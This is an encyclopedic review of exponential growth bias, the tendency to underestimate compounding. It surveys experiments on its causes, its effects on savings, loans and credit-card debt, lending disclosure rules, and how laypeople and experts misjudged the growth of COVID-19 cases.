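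Some investors have bought products with this property. A triple-leveraged exchange-traded fund moves each day by three times the percentage change in a stock index. If the index rises 10% one day and falls 9.1% the next, it returns to where it began, but the fund gains 30%, then loses 27.3%, and ends down about 5.5%. Many household investors were perplexed when such funds lost money while the index gained, and FINRA, an American securities regulator, warned about the effect in 2009. Ensthaler and colleagues used past values of the German DAX index to simulate a plain and a triple-leveraged fund over 2,000 trading days. Students overestimated the median outcome for both funds, and misjudged the spread and asymmetry of the outcomes far more for the leveraged one.

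### Adding percentages as if they were amounts

One proposed cause of the error is a habit of proportional reasoning. Someone who works twice as many hours at the same wage earns twice as much, and a person who applies the same rule to growth assumes that the total percentage increase doubles when the number of years doubles. This explains the simple-interest answers in Levy and Tasoff's sample and fits the method that many of Christandl and Fetchenhauer's participants said they used.

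People make the same mistake with only two percentages. Ensthaler and colleagues cite a study of shop discounts by Chen and Rao, who found that people treat 20% off followed by another 25% off as a 45% reduction. The correct reduction is 40%, because the second discount applies to the already reduced price. The calculation is short, so difficult arithmetic is unlikely to explain the error.

None of this evidence shows where the habit comes from. People may have overlearned proportion at school, or addition may just be the easiest thing to do with two percentages. The habit can't explain answers below the straight line, like those in Keren's task. And participants in the early experiments weren't given a percentage to add.

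### Staying close to the last number

Anchoring is a better explanation of those early experiments. People may start from the latest value in the series and adjust it upwards by too little. The fitted values in Wagenaar and Timmers allow a rough check. They imply that a typical student who saw five numbers multiplied the last one by about 2.9 when the series grew 2.7-fold per step, and by about 3.5 when it grew almost fivefold. Exponential growth over the next four steps would have multiplied it by 55 and 602 respectively. The students' answers thus depended heavily on the last number and hardly at all on the growth rate.

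Timmers and Wagenaar point to a similar effect that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found with a multiplication problem. People estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320, much better when they read it as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on than when they read it as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. Presumably they work out the first few steps and extrapolate, and 8 × 7 × 6 is 336 while 1 × 2 × 3 is 6. A belief that growth will slow down can't explain the difference, because the problem contains no forecast.

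Anchoring on the last printed number should matter less when people fill in the years one by one, because each answer gives them a new, higher starting point. But this didn't improve the estimates of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants. The error seems to begin earlier, when people judge how fast the series is growing, and not only when they adjust from its last value.

### Looking at only a few points

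People might misjudge how fast a quantity grows because they look at only three or four of the numbers. A quadratic can fit any three points perfectly, so someone who looks at only three can't tell that the curve steepens faster than a quadratic. Wagenaar and Timmers found that when students saw just three numbers, a polynomial accounted for their answers.

The explanation that students sample a few points failed for those who saw more numbers. If students had continued the last three numbers they saw as a quadratic, their answers for the series from 3 to 148 would have risen from 737 with three numbers to 1,100 with five and 1,315 with seven, but their answers fell. Sampling has the weakest direct support of the explanations considered here, and nobody in these experiments recorded which numbers the students looked at.

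### What remains when a calculator does the arithmetic

The remaining possible explanation is that the arithmetic is too hard. Few people can multiply by 1.1 thirty-two times in their heads. To measure how much of the error this explains, Cordes and colleagues asked the same people the same 14 questions twice, first with only pen and paper and then with a pocket calculator. They analysed answers from 76 second-year business students in Germany, all of whom had studied compound interest.

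For each answer $x$ and correct value $x^*$, Cordes and colleagues computed the absolute error percentage, $|x - x^*|/x^*$. They attributed the error that remained with a calculator to conceptual problems and the rest to arithmetic. Participants earned €15 for a perfect answer to one randomly chosen question, and the amount fell in proportion to their error.

The questions came in four levels of difficulty. At the first level, a student might estimate what €10,000 becomes after 32 years at 10%. At the second, students estimated the difference between two growing sums, such as a stock fund and a bond fund. At the third, they combined two rates, such as a 10% return and a 2% annual fee. The fourth involved regular saving, such as €1,000 a year for 36 years at 9%, where each deposit grows for a different length of time.

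| Level | Median error without calculator | Median error with calculator | Answers within 10%, without | Answers within 10%, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growing sum | 74% | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Difference between two sums | 71% | 0% | 5% | 87% |
| Two rates combined | 73% | 0.1% | 8% | 78% |
| Regular saving | 94% | 91% | 2% | 10% |

The calculator removed nearly all of the median error at the first three levels but almost none at the fourth, regular saving, because most students didn't know what to type in. The median error across all questions fell from 76% to zero, which doesn't reflect the failure on regular saving. The students seem to have had little sense of where the calculator would help, since they offered about as much money for it on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

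The first three rows do not show that exponential growth bias is mostly a problem of arithmetic. Cordes and colleagues deliberately chose students who knew the formula and so could use a calculator to apply it. Most of Levy and Tasoff's participants answered too low even though they could use calculators, but it is unclear how many used one.

The error in the bottom row is not entirely a misjudgement of growth either. Saving €1,000 a year for 36 years at 9% yields at least €236,000, and a person who adds up the deposits without any interest gets €36,000, which is 85% too low. But a third of the answers to similar questions from Levy and Tasoff were lower than the deposits alone, so those people had trouble with the addition as well. Levy and Tasoff therefore count an error as exponential growth bias only if it concerns how growth in one period adds to growth in another, a stricter definition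 than the general one in Stango and Zinman's appendix.

### Which explanation fits best

Hard arithmetic explains why people who know the formula have to guess, but not why they guess low. Without a calculator, the median answer of Cordes and colleagues' students was 54% too low when a question asked for a future value and 41% too high when it worked backwards from one. For example, having €100,000 in 30 years at 10% requires investing €5,731 today, but a calculation with simple interest gives €25,000. Difficulty alone would scatter the answers on both sides of the correct value, but these errors go in the direction that neglecting compounding would produce.

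When a question states a growth rate, the best-supported explanation for the direction of the error is that people treat percentages as fixed amounts. This explanation accounts for the exact simple-interest answers and the mistake with two discounts, and it correctly predicted that people would guess too high when growth is random and volatile. Difficult arithmetic makes the error more common because even people who know better resort to a rough estimate. For series of numbers, the evidence points instead to a poor sense of the growth factor and too much reliance on the last value, but this evidence is weaker because it comes largely from fitted parameters.

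The formulas describe people's answers, so they can't by themselves show what thinking produced them. Even questions at several horizons can't separate every pair of explanations. Suppose someone answers two questions about 10% growth for 30 periods, calculating the first correctly as 17.4 and linearizing the second to get 4. The average, 10.7, corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.8 in Levy and Tasoff's formula, although the person didn't partly compound in either answer. Levy and Tasoff estimated each participant's accuracy from ten questions and report considerable measurement error.

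Errors also depend on parts of a question that the formulas leave out. Schonger and Sele found that people underestimate the benefit of lowering a growth rate, and that this error is larger than their separate estimates at the two rates imply. A formula fitted to those estimates would therefore predict too small an error.

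## Savings, loans and credit cards

People who neglect compounding when they save or borrow tend to underestimate how much their savings will grow and the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments. Stango and Zinman showed in 2009 that treating exponential growth as linear can produce both errors. Economists have since asked whether people who make larger errors on survey questions also end up with less money, and whether the errors are the cause.

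### What savings become

McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, asked 77 members of the Irish public what €1,000 would become at 5% a year. For five years, the correct answer is €1,276, and the median participant gave the simple-interest answer, €1,250. For 20 years, the correct answer is €2,653 and simple interest gives €2,000. The median answer was about €2,230, so the typical participant allowed for some compounding over the longer period, but too little.

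The same people did much worse when asked about saving €1,000 every year. After 40 years at 5%, the fund would hold €126,840. With simple interest on each deposit, it would hold €81,000, but the median answer was only about €43,000, barely more than the €40,000 paid in. Ignoring compounding therefore explains only about half of the shortfall. The typical participant also left out nearly all of the simple interest, or failed to add up the deposits.

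McGowan and colleagues also tested 39 people at a conference on economics and psychology, most of them academic researchers, who had 30 seconds per question and no calculator. Their median answers for a 30-year period were slightly too high, by 4% for a single deposit and 8% for yearly deposits. Individual answers were still poor. For the single deposit, the middle half ranged from 58% to almost 400% of the correct value. The experts apparently knew to adjust for compounding, but not by how much.

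Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, found that 354 American adults underestimated future prices even more than future savings, with and without calculators. At 3% inflation, goods that cost $100 today will cost $243 in 30 years. A person who simply adds $3 a year expects them to cost $190, and so sets too low a savings target for retirement.

### The interest rate behind a monthly payment

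Suppose a shop lends a customer $1,000, to be repaid in 12 monthly instalments of $100. The annual percentage rate (APR), which is twelve times the monthly rate, is 35%, although the $200 in interest looks like a rate of 20%. The customer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month and roughly half of it on average over the year, so the interest is much more than 20% of the average debt.

This error may look unrelated to compounding, but linearizing leads to exactly the same 20%. For a loan $L$ with a monthly interest rate $i$ and $T$ payments, each payment is

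$$m = Li + \frac{Li}{(1+i)^T - 1}$$

The first term is a month's interest on the whole loan. The second is the amount the borrower would have to save each month, at the same interest rate, to have $L$ by the end of the loan. A person who linearizes replaces $(1+i)^T$ with $1+iT$, which turns the second term into $L/T$, or $83.33 in the example. That leaves $16.67 of the $100 payment as interest, so the person estimates a rate of 1.67% a month, or 20% a year. The correct monthly rate is 2.92%.

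People who linearize underestimate a loan's interest rate only because the borrower repays in instalments. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays $2,000 in one payment ten years later, linearizing gives 10% a year, which is higher than the true rate of 7.2%. For instalment loans, the size of the underestimate depends on the loan's length. At a true APR of 10%, a person who linearizes estimates 5.5% for a one-year loan and 7.2% for a 30-year mortgage, so short loans seem cheaper than long ones.

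### A question about furniture

Stango and Zinman measured the loan error with data from the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large survey of American households. In 1983, respondents imagined buying $1,000 worth of furniture and paying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. They said how much they would expect to repay in total, and then what interest rate those payments implied. The measure of bias is the difference between the stated rate and the true rate for the same repayments. For example, repaying $1,200 implies a true rate of about 35%, so someone who answered 20% was about 15 percentage points too low.

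Stango and Zinman report in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an earlier working paper, that when the repayments implied an APR of 50%, the typical consumer underestimated it by roughly 30 points. Linearizing would produce a smaller error, since the straight-line answer for a one-year loan at 50% is 29%, which is 21 points too low. Levy and Tasoff point out that people's answers also depend on what they believe about typical interest rates. Someone who can't do the calculation might name a familiar rate.

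Households with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less, held a smaller share of their portfolios in stocks and had lower net worth. They did not have more long-term debt. Misjudging interest rates would explain this pattern, because linearizing distorts the rate on a short loan more than the rate on a mortgage. General carelessness with money would explain it less well, since it should affect mortgages too.

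Stango and Zinman found little evidence that their measure was only a proxy for broader financial sophistication. But the measure rests on a single question that requires several steps of arithmetic, and respondents were not paid for accuracy. Levy and Tasoff consider the question about as complex as the hardest ones in their own survey, which concerned regular saving and on which people made errors unrelated to compounding.

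### Paying people for accurate answers

Levy and Tasoff based their measure on ten simpler questions and paid participants for accuracy. They invited 990 members of a panel chosen to represent the American population, and 569 took part. In one question, an asset starts at $100 and grows by 10% per period, and participants had to say how much a second asset, which does not grow, must be worth to match it after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while assuming straight-line growth gives $300. An answer within 10% of the correct value earned 80 cents, and less accurate answers earned less or nothing. Participants had a week to finish.

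Levy and Tasoff estimated each person's accuracy from ten answers, on a scale where 0 means simple interest and 1 means correct compounding. They put the typical American between 0.5 and 0.6, which means answering roughly $365 to $400 when the correct answer is $673. They classed a third of participants as fully biased, with an accuracy of exactly zero.

That classification was only moderately stable. Participants later answered ten more questions of the same kind. Of the 126 people who had scored zero on the first set and received no help from the researchers, 78 scored zero again. Accuracy was unrelated to age, sex, race and education.

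How much an error costs depends on the loan or investment. At 5% interest for 20 periods, a fully biased person, who ignores compounding, underestimates the final value by 25%, and someone with an accuracy of 0.9 underestimates it by only 5%. Errors can be much larger for payday loans, which are small short-term loans at very high interest. A debt that grows by 1% a day becomes about 38 times as large in a year if the borrower pays nothing. A fully biased person expects it to become only 4.65 times as large, and even someone with an accuracy of 0.9 underestimates the final debt by about 30%.

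Underestimating growth can make people save more or less. To have $100,000 in 20 years at 5%, a person needs to invest $37,689 today. Someone who assumes linear growth thinks it takes $50,000, and will save too much if determined to reach the target. But the same person may decide that saving isn't worthwhile, since each dollar seems to turn into $2 instead of $2.65. In Levy and Tasoff's model, biased people also overestimate what their future income is worth today. They treat $100,000 of salary due in 20 years as worth $50,000 now, feel richer than they are, and spend more.

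To see which effect is stronger, Levy and Tasoff compared accuracy with savings and investments for the 296 participants whose financial records they had. This comparison produced the 55 to 90% advantage for people who compound correctly. The higher figure comes from weighting the sample to match the population. In dollars, the difference was about $88,000 to $93,000. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, and the standard error on the 55% figure implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 120%.

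### Retirement savings and impatience

People might also save too little because they are impatient, so Goda and colleagues measured both exponential growth bias and present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present over any later time. They asked 2,315 American adults about compound growth and impatience in two separate surveys, several weeks apart, so that one set of questions would not influence answers to the other.

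Five paid questions measured how accurately participants judged growth. About 32% ignored compounding, 39% allowed for too little of it, 20% were accurate and 9% overestimated growth. Participants also made choices that measured present bias, such as between $100 today and a larger sum in a year, and between $120 in a year and a larger sum in two years. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 today and $150 in a year, and also between $120 in a year and $150 in two years. This person would accept 67 cents per dollar to avoid a one-year wait that starts today, but would need 80 cents per dollar to avoid one that starts in a year, and this extra impatience about the present is present bias.

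Goda and colleagues found almost no correlation between exponential growth bias and present bias, so impatience is unlikely to explain why people who misjudge growth save less. The table shows how much more they estimate a person who compounds correctly has saved for retirement at 65 than one who assumes linear growth. For comparison, people in their sixties had saved about $187,000 on average.

| Characteristics held constant | Difference in retirement savings |
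|---|---|
| Impatience, age, sex, family, race, state and attitude to risk | $77,000 |
| The same, plus income, education and retirement status | $48,000 |
| The same, plus financial literacy and reasoning ability | $40,000 |

The estimate in the last row has a 95% confidence interval of about $9,000 to $72,000. When Goda and colleagues analysed proportional differences instead of dollar amounts, the link was no longer statistically significant once they included all the controls. They think this is because the bias matters mainly for people with substantial savings, and they found a significant link only among people with above-average incomes. If both biases reduce saving, they calculate that eliminating them would raise retirement savings by about 12%.

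The source of the difference in savings is unclear. Goda and colleagues did not find that accurate people contributed more to their pension plans, invested more in shares or had a higher net worth. But the survey could easily have missed a difference in contributions. At a 5% return, an extra $27 a month (about $320 a year) over 40 years produces the $40,000, and the standard error on yearly contributions was $649. They also found weak evidence that people who linearize were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used a payday loan in the past five years, compared with an average of 8%.

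### Does the bias cause low savings?

All of these studies compare people who already differ, so those who misjudge growth may save less for other reasons, most obviously poor financial knowledge. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy*, Almenberg and Gerdes (2012) found that Swedish adults with more bias scored lower on standard measures of financial literacy. They warned that studies of the bias and household finance could give misleading results unless they adequately controlled for literacy.

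When Goda and colleagues controlled for financial literacy and reasoning ability in their final estimate, the difference in savings fell from $48,000 to $40,000, so these account for only a small part of it. In their sample, unlike the Swedish one, accuracy about growth had no relationship with financial literacy once they allowed for other characteristics. The two results may differ because Goda and colleagues measured literacy with a common three-question test that doesn't isolate compound interest.

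A short reasoning test is also an imperfect control because it measures ability with error. If it misses real differences in ability, the growth questions may pick them up, making the bias seem more important than it is. For 1,287 participants, Goda and colleagues were able to replace their own five questions with scores from a 45-question intelligence test. The estimated difference in this group rose only slightly, from about $57,000 to $60,000. The growth questions were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.21 between accuracy scores from repeated tests. This kind of noise tends to make the link with savings look weaker than it is.

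The causation could also run the other way, with people learning about compound interest by having savings. Goda and colleagues argue that people with higher incomes should then be more accurate, since they have more opportunities to save, but accuracy barely varied with income. This test is indirect, because people with the same income can have very different experience of saving. Foltice and Langer (2015), in *Exponential Growth Bias Matters*, found that American students who had used savings products were less biased, while those with debts were more biased. The savers may have learned from experience, or less biased students may have been more willing to save.

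Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by changing what people know about growth. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), Craig McKenzie and Michael Liersch asked people to estimate the result of regular saving, and to judge whether someone who saved less but started earlier would be better off than someone who saved more but started later. Suppose, for illustration, that one person saves $1,000 a year for 40 years at 10%, while another waits 20 years and then saves $2,000 a year for 20 years at the same rate. Both pay in $40,000, but the first ends up with about $443,000 and the second with about $115,000. To catch up, the late starter would have to save more than $7,700 a year.

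McKenzie and Liersch found that people strongly underestimated the growth of regular savings, and that showing them how savings compound made them intend to save more. This is evidence that misjudging growth affects people's plans, though people may not carry out those plans. As McGowan and colleagues note, the participants were mostly undergraduates, and the questions assumed returns of 5% or 10% over 40 years. At 5%, the late starter in the example would need to save about $3,650 a year, which makes delay much less expensive, though still expensive.

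Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2017), in *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias*, studied actual choices between a payment in one month and a larger one in seven months. Participants sometimes saw the larger amount and sometimes saw only the monthly interest rate that produced it. The payments were the same in both cases, so a person who compounded the interest correctly would make the same choices. But 46% of participants demanded a higher interest rate to wait when they saw only the rate.

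This design uses each person as their own control, which avoids comparing people with different incomes or habits. Describing a delay in terms of interest is unlikely to explain the result by itself, since Levy and Tasoff cite research in which doing so made people more patient. But over six months at 2% a month, compounding raises the total interest only from 12% to 12.6%, so some participants may have had trouble converting a rate into an amount at all. The estimated bias also fell by half when Königsheim and colleagues accounted for people valuing each extra euro less as they receive more.

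Researchers in the United States and China also gave randomly chosen savers projections of their future income or lessons on compound interest in field experiments, and contributions rose. These experiments are the best evidence that information about growth can change real saving, but a projection or lesson may also remind people to save or make retirement more vivid. The bias therefore probably lowers saving to some extent. The $40,000 difference is not a reliable measure of how much, because people who compound correctly may differ from the others in ways the surveys did not record.

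### What lenders have to disclose

The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to disclose a loan's annual percentage rate (APR), which spares borrowers part of the calculation. Someone who buys $1,000 of furniture on credit and repays it in twelve monthly payments of $100 can read the 35% APR on the contract instead of inferring it from the payments. If lenders didn't have to disclose the rate, they could advertise a low monthly payment and charge more to customers who can't work it out.

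Stango and Zinman (2011), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes*, tested whether lenders charged biased borrowers more when they could obscure the interest rate. They used differences in how strictly regulators enforced the Act across lenders and over time. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, the most and least biased borrowers paid more similar rates where enforcement was strong, which suggests that lenders had been doing this. This is stronger evidence that the bias costs borrowers money than a correlation between bias and debt, because the cost changed with the information borrowers received. However, disclosure would also help people who are uninformed for other reasons, so the result may not be due to neglect of compounding alone.

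A disclosed rate is useful only to borrowers who understand it. *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren't enough*, an *American Banker* op-ed by Nahal Heydari and a co-author, describes a survey that asked consumers about credit card disclosures they read on smartphones and other computers. More than half scored below 65%, and fewer than 4% scored at least 90%.

Teichman and Zamir argue that lenders should state the cost of borrowing in dollars wherever possible, because many people can't work it out from an interest rate. This might help people with credit card debt. Suppose someone owes $3,000 at an APR of 20% and makes no further purchases. The first month's interest is $50, so a payment of $60 reduces the debt by only $10. At $60 a month, clearing the balance takes about nine years and costs around $3,500 in interest. Paying $111.49 a month clears it in three years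 for about $1,000 in interest.

Since the CARD Act of 2009, American credit card statements have had to show a similar comparison, including the payment that would clear the balance in 36 months and the interest this would save. The disclosure slightly increased the share of accounts paying that amount but had no detectable effect on total payments. This weakens the case that dollar figures will solve the problem. However, cardholders see the comparison only after they have run up the debt, and many may not have the money to pay more. A dollar figure might have more influence when someone is still choosing a loan.

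Teichman and Zamir think some settings also need binding rules. They suggest barring lenders from compounding interest more often than borrowers make payments. For example, a lender could not compound the interest daily on a loan with monthly payments. Borrowers who paid in full and on time would then never owe interest on interest, whether or not they understood compounding.

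## Judgements of COVID-19 case growth

In March 2020, reported COVID-19 cases in the United States doubled about every three days, and news outlets published the latest total every day. Psychologists and economists could now study exponential growth bias using a real quantity that frightened people, and compare people's guesses with the actual counts. However, a case count is harder to use as a benchmark than a sum of money at compound interest, because it depends on how many people get tested and how governments and the public respond to the outbreak.

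### Recalling five days of cases

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, to guess the total number of cases on each day from 17 to 21 March 2020. Those days had just passed, so participants were recalling growth rather than forecasting it. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, starting too high for the first three days and ending too low for the last two. The guesses understated growth over the period by 45.7%.

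The table shows what such an error looks like. It is an illustration that starts from 100 cases, not the participants' actual guesses.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every three days | 100 | 126 | 159 | 200 | 252 |
| Adding the first day's increase each day | 100 | 126 | 152 | 178 | 204 |
| A straight line with 45.7% less growth | 120 | 141 | 161 | 182 | 203 |

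A person who linearizes from the correct starting point, as in the second row, never guesses too high. The participants' guesses looked more like the third row. They may have had a recent total in mind and not reduced it enough for the earlier days. Someone who vaguely remembers a number from the news, and isn't sure which day it belongs to, would also produce a flattened line, even if cases had grown by a constant amount. Lammers and colleagues did not test a series with constant increases for comparison, whereas Ciccione and colleagues used straight lines as a control in their scatterplot experiments. The straightness of the guesses is also weak evidence by itself, because exponential growth at this rate is nearly straight over five days. A straight line from 100 to 252 is never more than 11% away from the true curve.

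Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did, and their guesses curved upwards less. Their guesses for the first three days were higher than the liberals', so they did not simply think that fewer people had the virus. Lammers and colleagues attribute the difference to President Trump, who had played down the virus. But they measured participants' ideology, not which statements participants had heard or believed, so differences in news habits or local outbreaks could also explain the result. The study did not test whether conservatives are worse at compounding in general. If they are not, people's impressions of a real epidemic must depend partly on things other than their grasp of exponential growth.

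In two further experiments, Lammers and colleagues found that correcting the error increased support for social distancing.

### Predicting the next two weeks

In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) asked 334 people in 43 countries, recruited through Mechanical Turk, to forecast case counts. Participants saw three weekly counts from an unnamed country (Germany, the United States, France or Spain, but never their own) and predicted the counts for weeks 4 and 5, which had already passed. They did this for two countries, at an early and a later phase of each outbreak, and could earn 25 cents for a prediction within 5% of the true number.

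| | Actual cases | Median prediction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early phase, week 4 | 1,540 | 521 | 66% |
| Early phase, week 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 | 88% |
| Later phase, week 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 | 46% |
| Later phase, week 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 | 68% |

Banerjee and colleagues summarise these results as underprediction of 42% for week 4 and 46% for week 5. These figures seem milder than the results in the table because they were calculated from logarithms. The 42% is the share of the exponent that the median participant missed, like $\theta$ in Stango and Zinman's formula. If cases grow tenfold in a week, a person with a bias of 0.42 expects them to grow by a factor of $10^{0.58}$, or 3.8, and gives a number that is 62% too low.

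The predictions curved upwards, but much less than the actual case counts did, and were closer to a straight line than to those counts.

Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of countries. Banerjee and colleagues picked four that COVID-19 had hit hard by 21 March. Many countries had a few cases in their first weeks, but these four went on to have some of the largest outbreaks, so predictions that were right on average for all countries would still have been too low for them. The problem is worst in the early phase, when cases rose sixfold between weeks 4 and 5, a jump that was hard to predict from three small case counts.

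Banerjee and colleagues randomly showed some participants a graph and others the raw numbers, and those who saw the numbers underestimated growth less. Because the format was assigned at random, the choice of countries can't explain this difference. Wagenaar and Sagaria had also found less underestimation with numbers than with graphs in 1975.

Two other results are harder to interpret. People with a university degree underestimated more than people without one. If the error came from weak arithmetic, one would expect the opposite. People in countries with at least 1,000 cases also underestimated more than people in countries with fewer than 100. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in the harder-hit countries had grown tired of precautions and paid less attention, but they call their evidence only suggestive. Those participants may also have expected other countries to impose restrictions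 like their own.

### Bias and compliance with safety measures

Banerjee and colleagues also asked participants how often in the past week they had washed their hands, used sanitizer, stayed at home, avoided gatherings, kept their distance, minimised contact and worn a mask. They combined the answers into one index of compliance. People with more bias scored lower on the index, found it more acceptable to break the rules, and were more satisfied with their government's response. (The published abstract mistakenly states the link with compliance the wrong way round.)

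People with more exponential growth bias were less likely to stay at home and avoid gatherings, but more likely to wear masks. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because people who went out more needed masks on public transport and in other public places.

Participants reported their own behaviour, and Mechanical Turk users don't represent their countries' populations. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the study to show that the bias causes lower compliance. They also cite a survey by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in Canada, Britain and the United States. People who did better on measures of reasoning had fewer misconceptions about COVID-19 but did not consistently plan to change their behaviour more. Knowing how fast a virus spreads may do little to change the behaviour of someone who can't work from home or thinks the illness is mild.

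A systematic review of this research would be useful, because the individual studies are small and use different measures. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) published a protocol for such a review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. They searched in January 2022 and found 365 distinct records, from which 11 studies qualified. They judged the studies too different to combine statistically, so they planned to summarise them in words and assess each study's risk of bias. They expected to submit the review in June 2023, but the results do not appear to have been published.

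### Forecasts by experts and laypeople

Most participants in these studies were not specialists. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020 for four predictions about the end of the year. They recruited the experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, through social media. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

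| | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Only the number of deaths is a direct count. Recchia and colleagues took the fatality rates from later estimates by Imperial College London and divided UK deaths by the UK fatality rate to estimate the number of infections.

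The experts underestimated deaths by 60% and infections by 37%. Laypeople were further off, especially on infections, where their median estimate was about a twenty-fifth of the actual number. They also greatly overestimated the fatality rates, which, unlike deaths and infections, do not compound. Their errors on infections and fatality rates would both make sense if many of them were thinking of confirmed cases and overlooked undetected infections.

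The forecasts of deaths do not measure exponential growth bias, because Britain was already in lockdown and the number of deaths depended on how long the restrictions lasted and what happened in the autumn. Compounding the March growth rate until December could not have given a sensible answer, because one million infections that double every three days become 64 million in 18 days, nearly the whole British population.

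For each question, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about three-quarters of the ranges would have contained it. For UK deaths, only 36% of the experts' ranges did, compared with 16% for numerate laypeople and 10% for all laypeople. The experts did best on the UK fatality rate, where 57% of their ranges contained the outcome. Recchia and colleagues note that they asked for the best estimate first, which may have kept people's ranges too close to it.

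Forecasts from March come closer to testing the bias because cases were still growing quickly. Recchia and colleagues cite a mid-March German survey in which people predicted the country's COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year. The actual number passed the median prediction 16 days after the survey. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that healthcare workers in Britain made better predictions in March than other people did, but both groups underestimated the pandemic's scale and duration.

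*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) provides the best record of expert forecasts early in the pandemic. McAndrew and Reich surveyed American infectious disease modellers every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020. In total, 41 experts took part, with about 19 in a typical week. At the start of each week, the experts predicted how many cases the country would have reported by Sunday, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities into one forecast.

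In the first four surveys, the median of the combined forecast was on average 51% too low. When cases double every three days, an underestimate of that size puts a forecaster about three days behind the outbreak. From the fifth survey on, the average error was 2.5%. In the first five surveys, the typical expert did worse than a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster", who treats every number between the experts' lowest and highest answers as equally likely.

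The experts' predictions began to improve around the time McAndrew and Reich started sending them feedback on earlier ones. The feedback may have helped, but the task was also changing. Early on, testing was scarce, and reported cases could jump when laboratories tested more people as well as when the virus spread. Even an expert who calculated exponential growth perfectly would have missed a jump caused by increased testing.

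The experts allowed for outcomes well above their medians. McAndrew and Reich report that the 90% intervals of all thirteen combined forecasts contained the number of reported cases, but two narrower 80% intervals reported by Recchia and colleagues were too low. The experts' 80% interval for 22 March ran from 7,061 to 24,180 cases, but the true number was 33,404. For 29 March it ran from 10,500 to 81,500, but the true number was 139,061, which was above the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 modellers.

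The same experts predicted between about 150,000 and 250,000 American deaths by the end of 2020, depending on the survey. The count reached 336,802, so these forecasts were again too low. But in mid-March, when there had been fewer than 100 deaths, the experts had already put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%.

Experts therefore mostly erred on the low side in early 2020, though by less than laypeople. But Recchia and colleagues point out that published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high. Of seven forecasts presented as best cases, four still predicted more deaths than occurred. If growth bias dominated expert forecasts of epidemics, we would expect the Ebola forecasts to be too low as well. People's judgement can also do better than formal models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three later comparisons,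 two on COVID-19 and one on flu-like illness, in which people tended to predict cases better than the models did. In the COVID-19 studies, however, the combined forecast of several models predicted deaths better than people did.

### Did officials delay because of the bias?

When infections double every three days, waiting a week to take an effective measure means about five times as many infections when it starts. Several writers have suggested that governments delayed action because officials misjudged the growth. *Is my visualization better than yours* (2023), a study of graphs of COVID-19 cases, states that both the public and government officials tended to misperceive the growth.

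The support for this claim is thin. It rests partly on a paper by Lammers and colleagues, who tested members of the public. They describe President Trump as showing exponential growth bias, but base this on a press conference where he emphasized the low number of early cases. A politician might do that because he expects slow growth, or because he wants to calm the public or protect the economy. Berg and colleagues write that even heads of state failed to respond or played down the virus, but they also cite Lammers and colleagues. The three papers seem to agree, but none measured how an official judged growth.

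Poor data is another plausible reason for delay. The experts in McAndrew and Reich's surveys estimated that tests had detected between 6% and 16% of infections. Later models mostly implied a far smaller share, in some cases as low as 0.1%, though with great uncertainty. For early March, estimates made at the time were 100 to 1,000 times lower than those made a year later. A hundredfold undercount equals six to seven doublings, so an official who believed the contemporary estimates could have thought the epidemic was 20 days younger than it was, even if they calculated the growth correctly.

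Officials may also have had the wrong growth rate. Many early studies focused on the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* warns that estimates of this number depend on the model's assumptions, and that the attention they received overshadowed the growth rate. In a simulated outbreak in *Correlation of viral loads in disease transmission could affect early estimates*, the estimated reproduction number rose from 1.96 on day 26 to 4.02 on day 50. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* analyzes deaths in 20 American locations and suggests that models underestimate how easily a virus spreads if they ignore the precautions people take as deaths rise. The paper suggests that this may contribute to late or weak measures.

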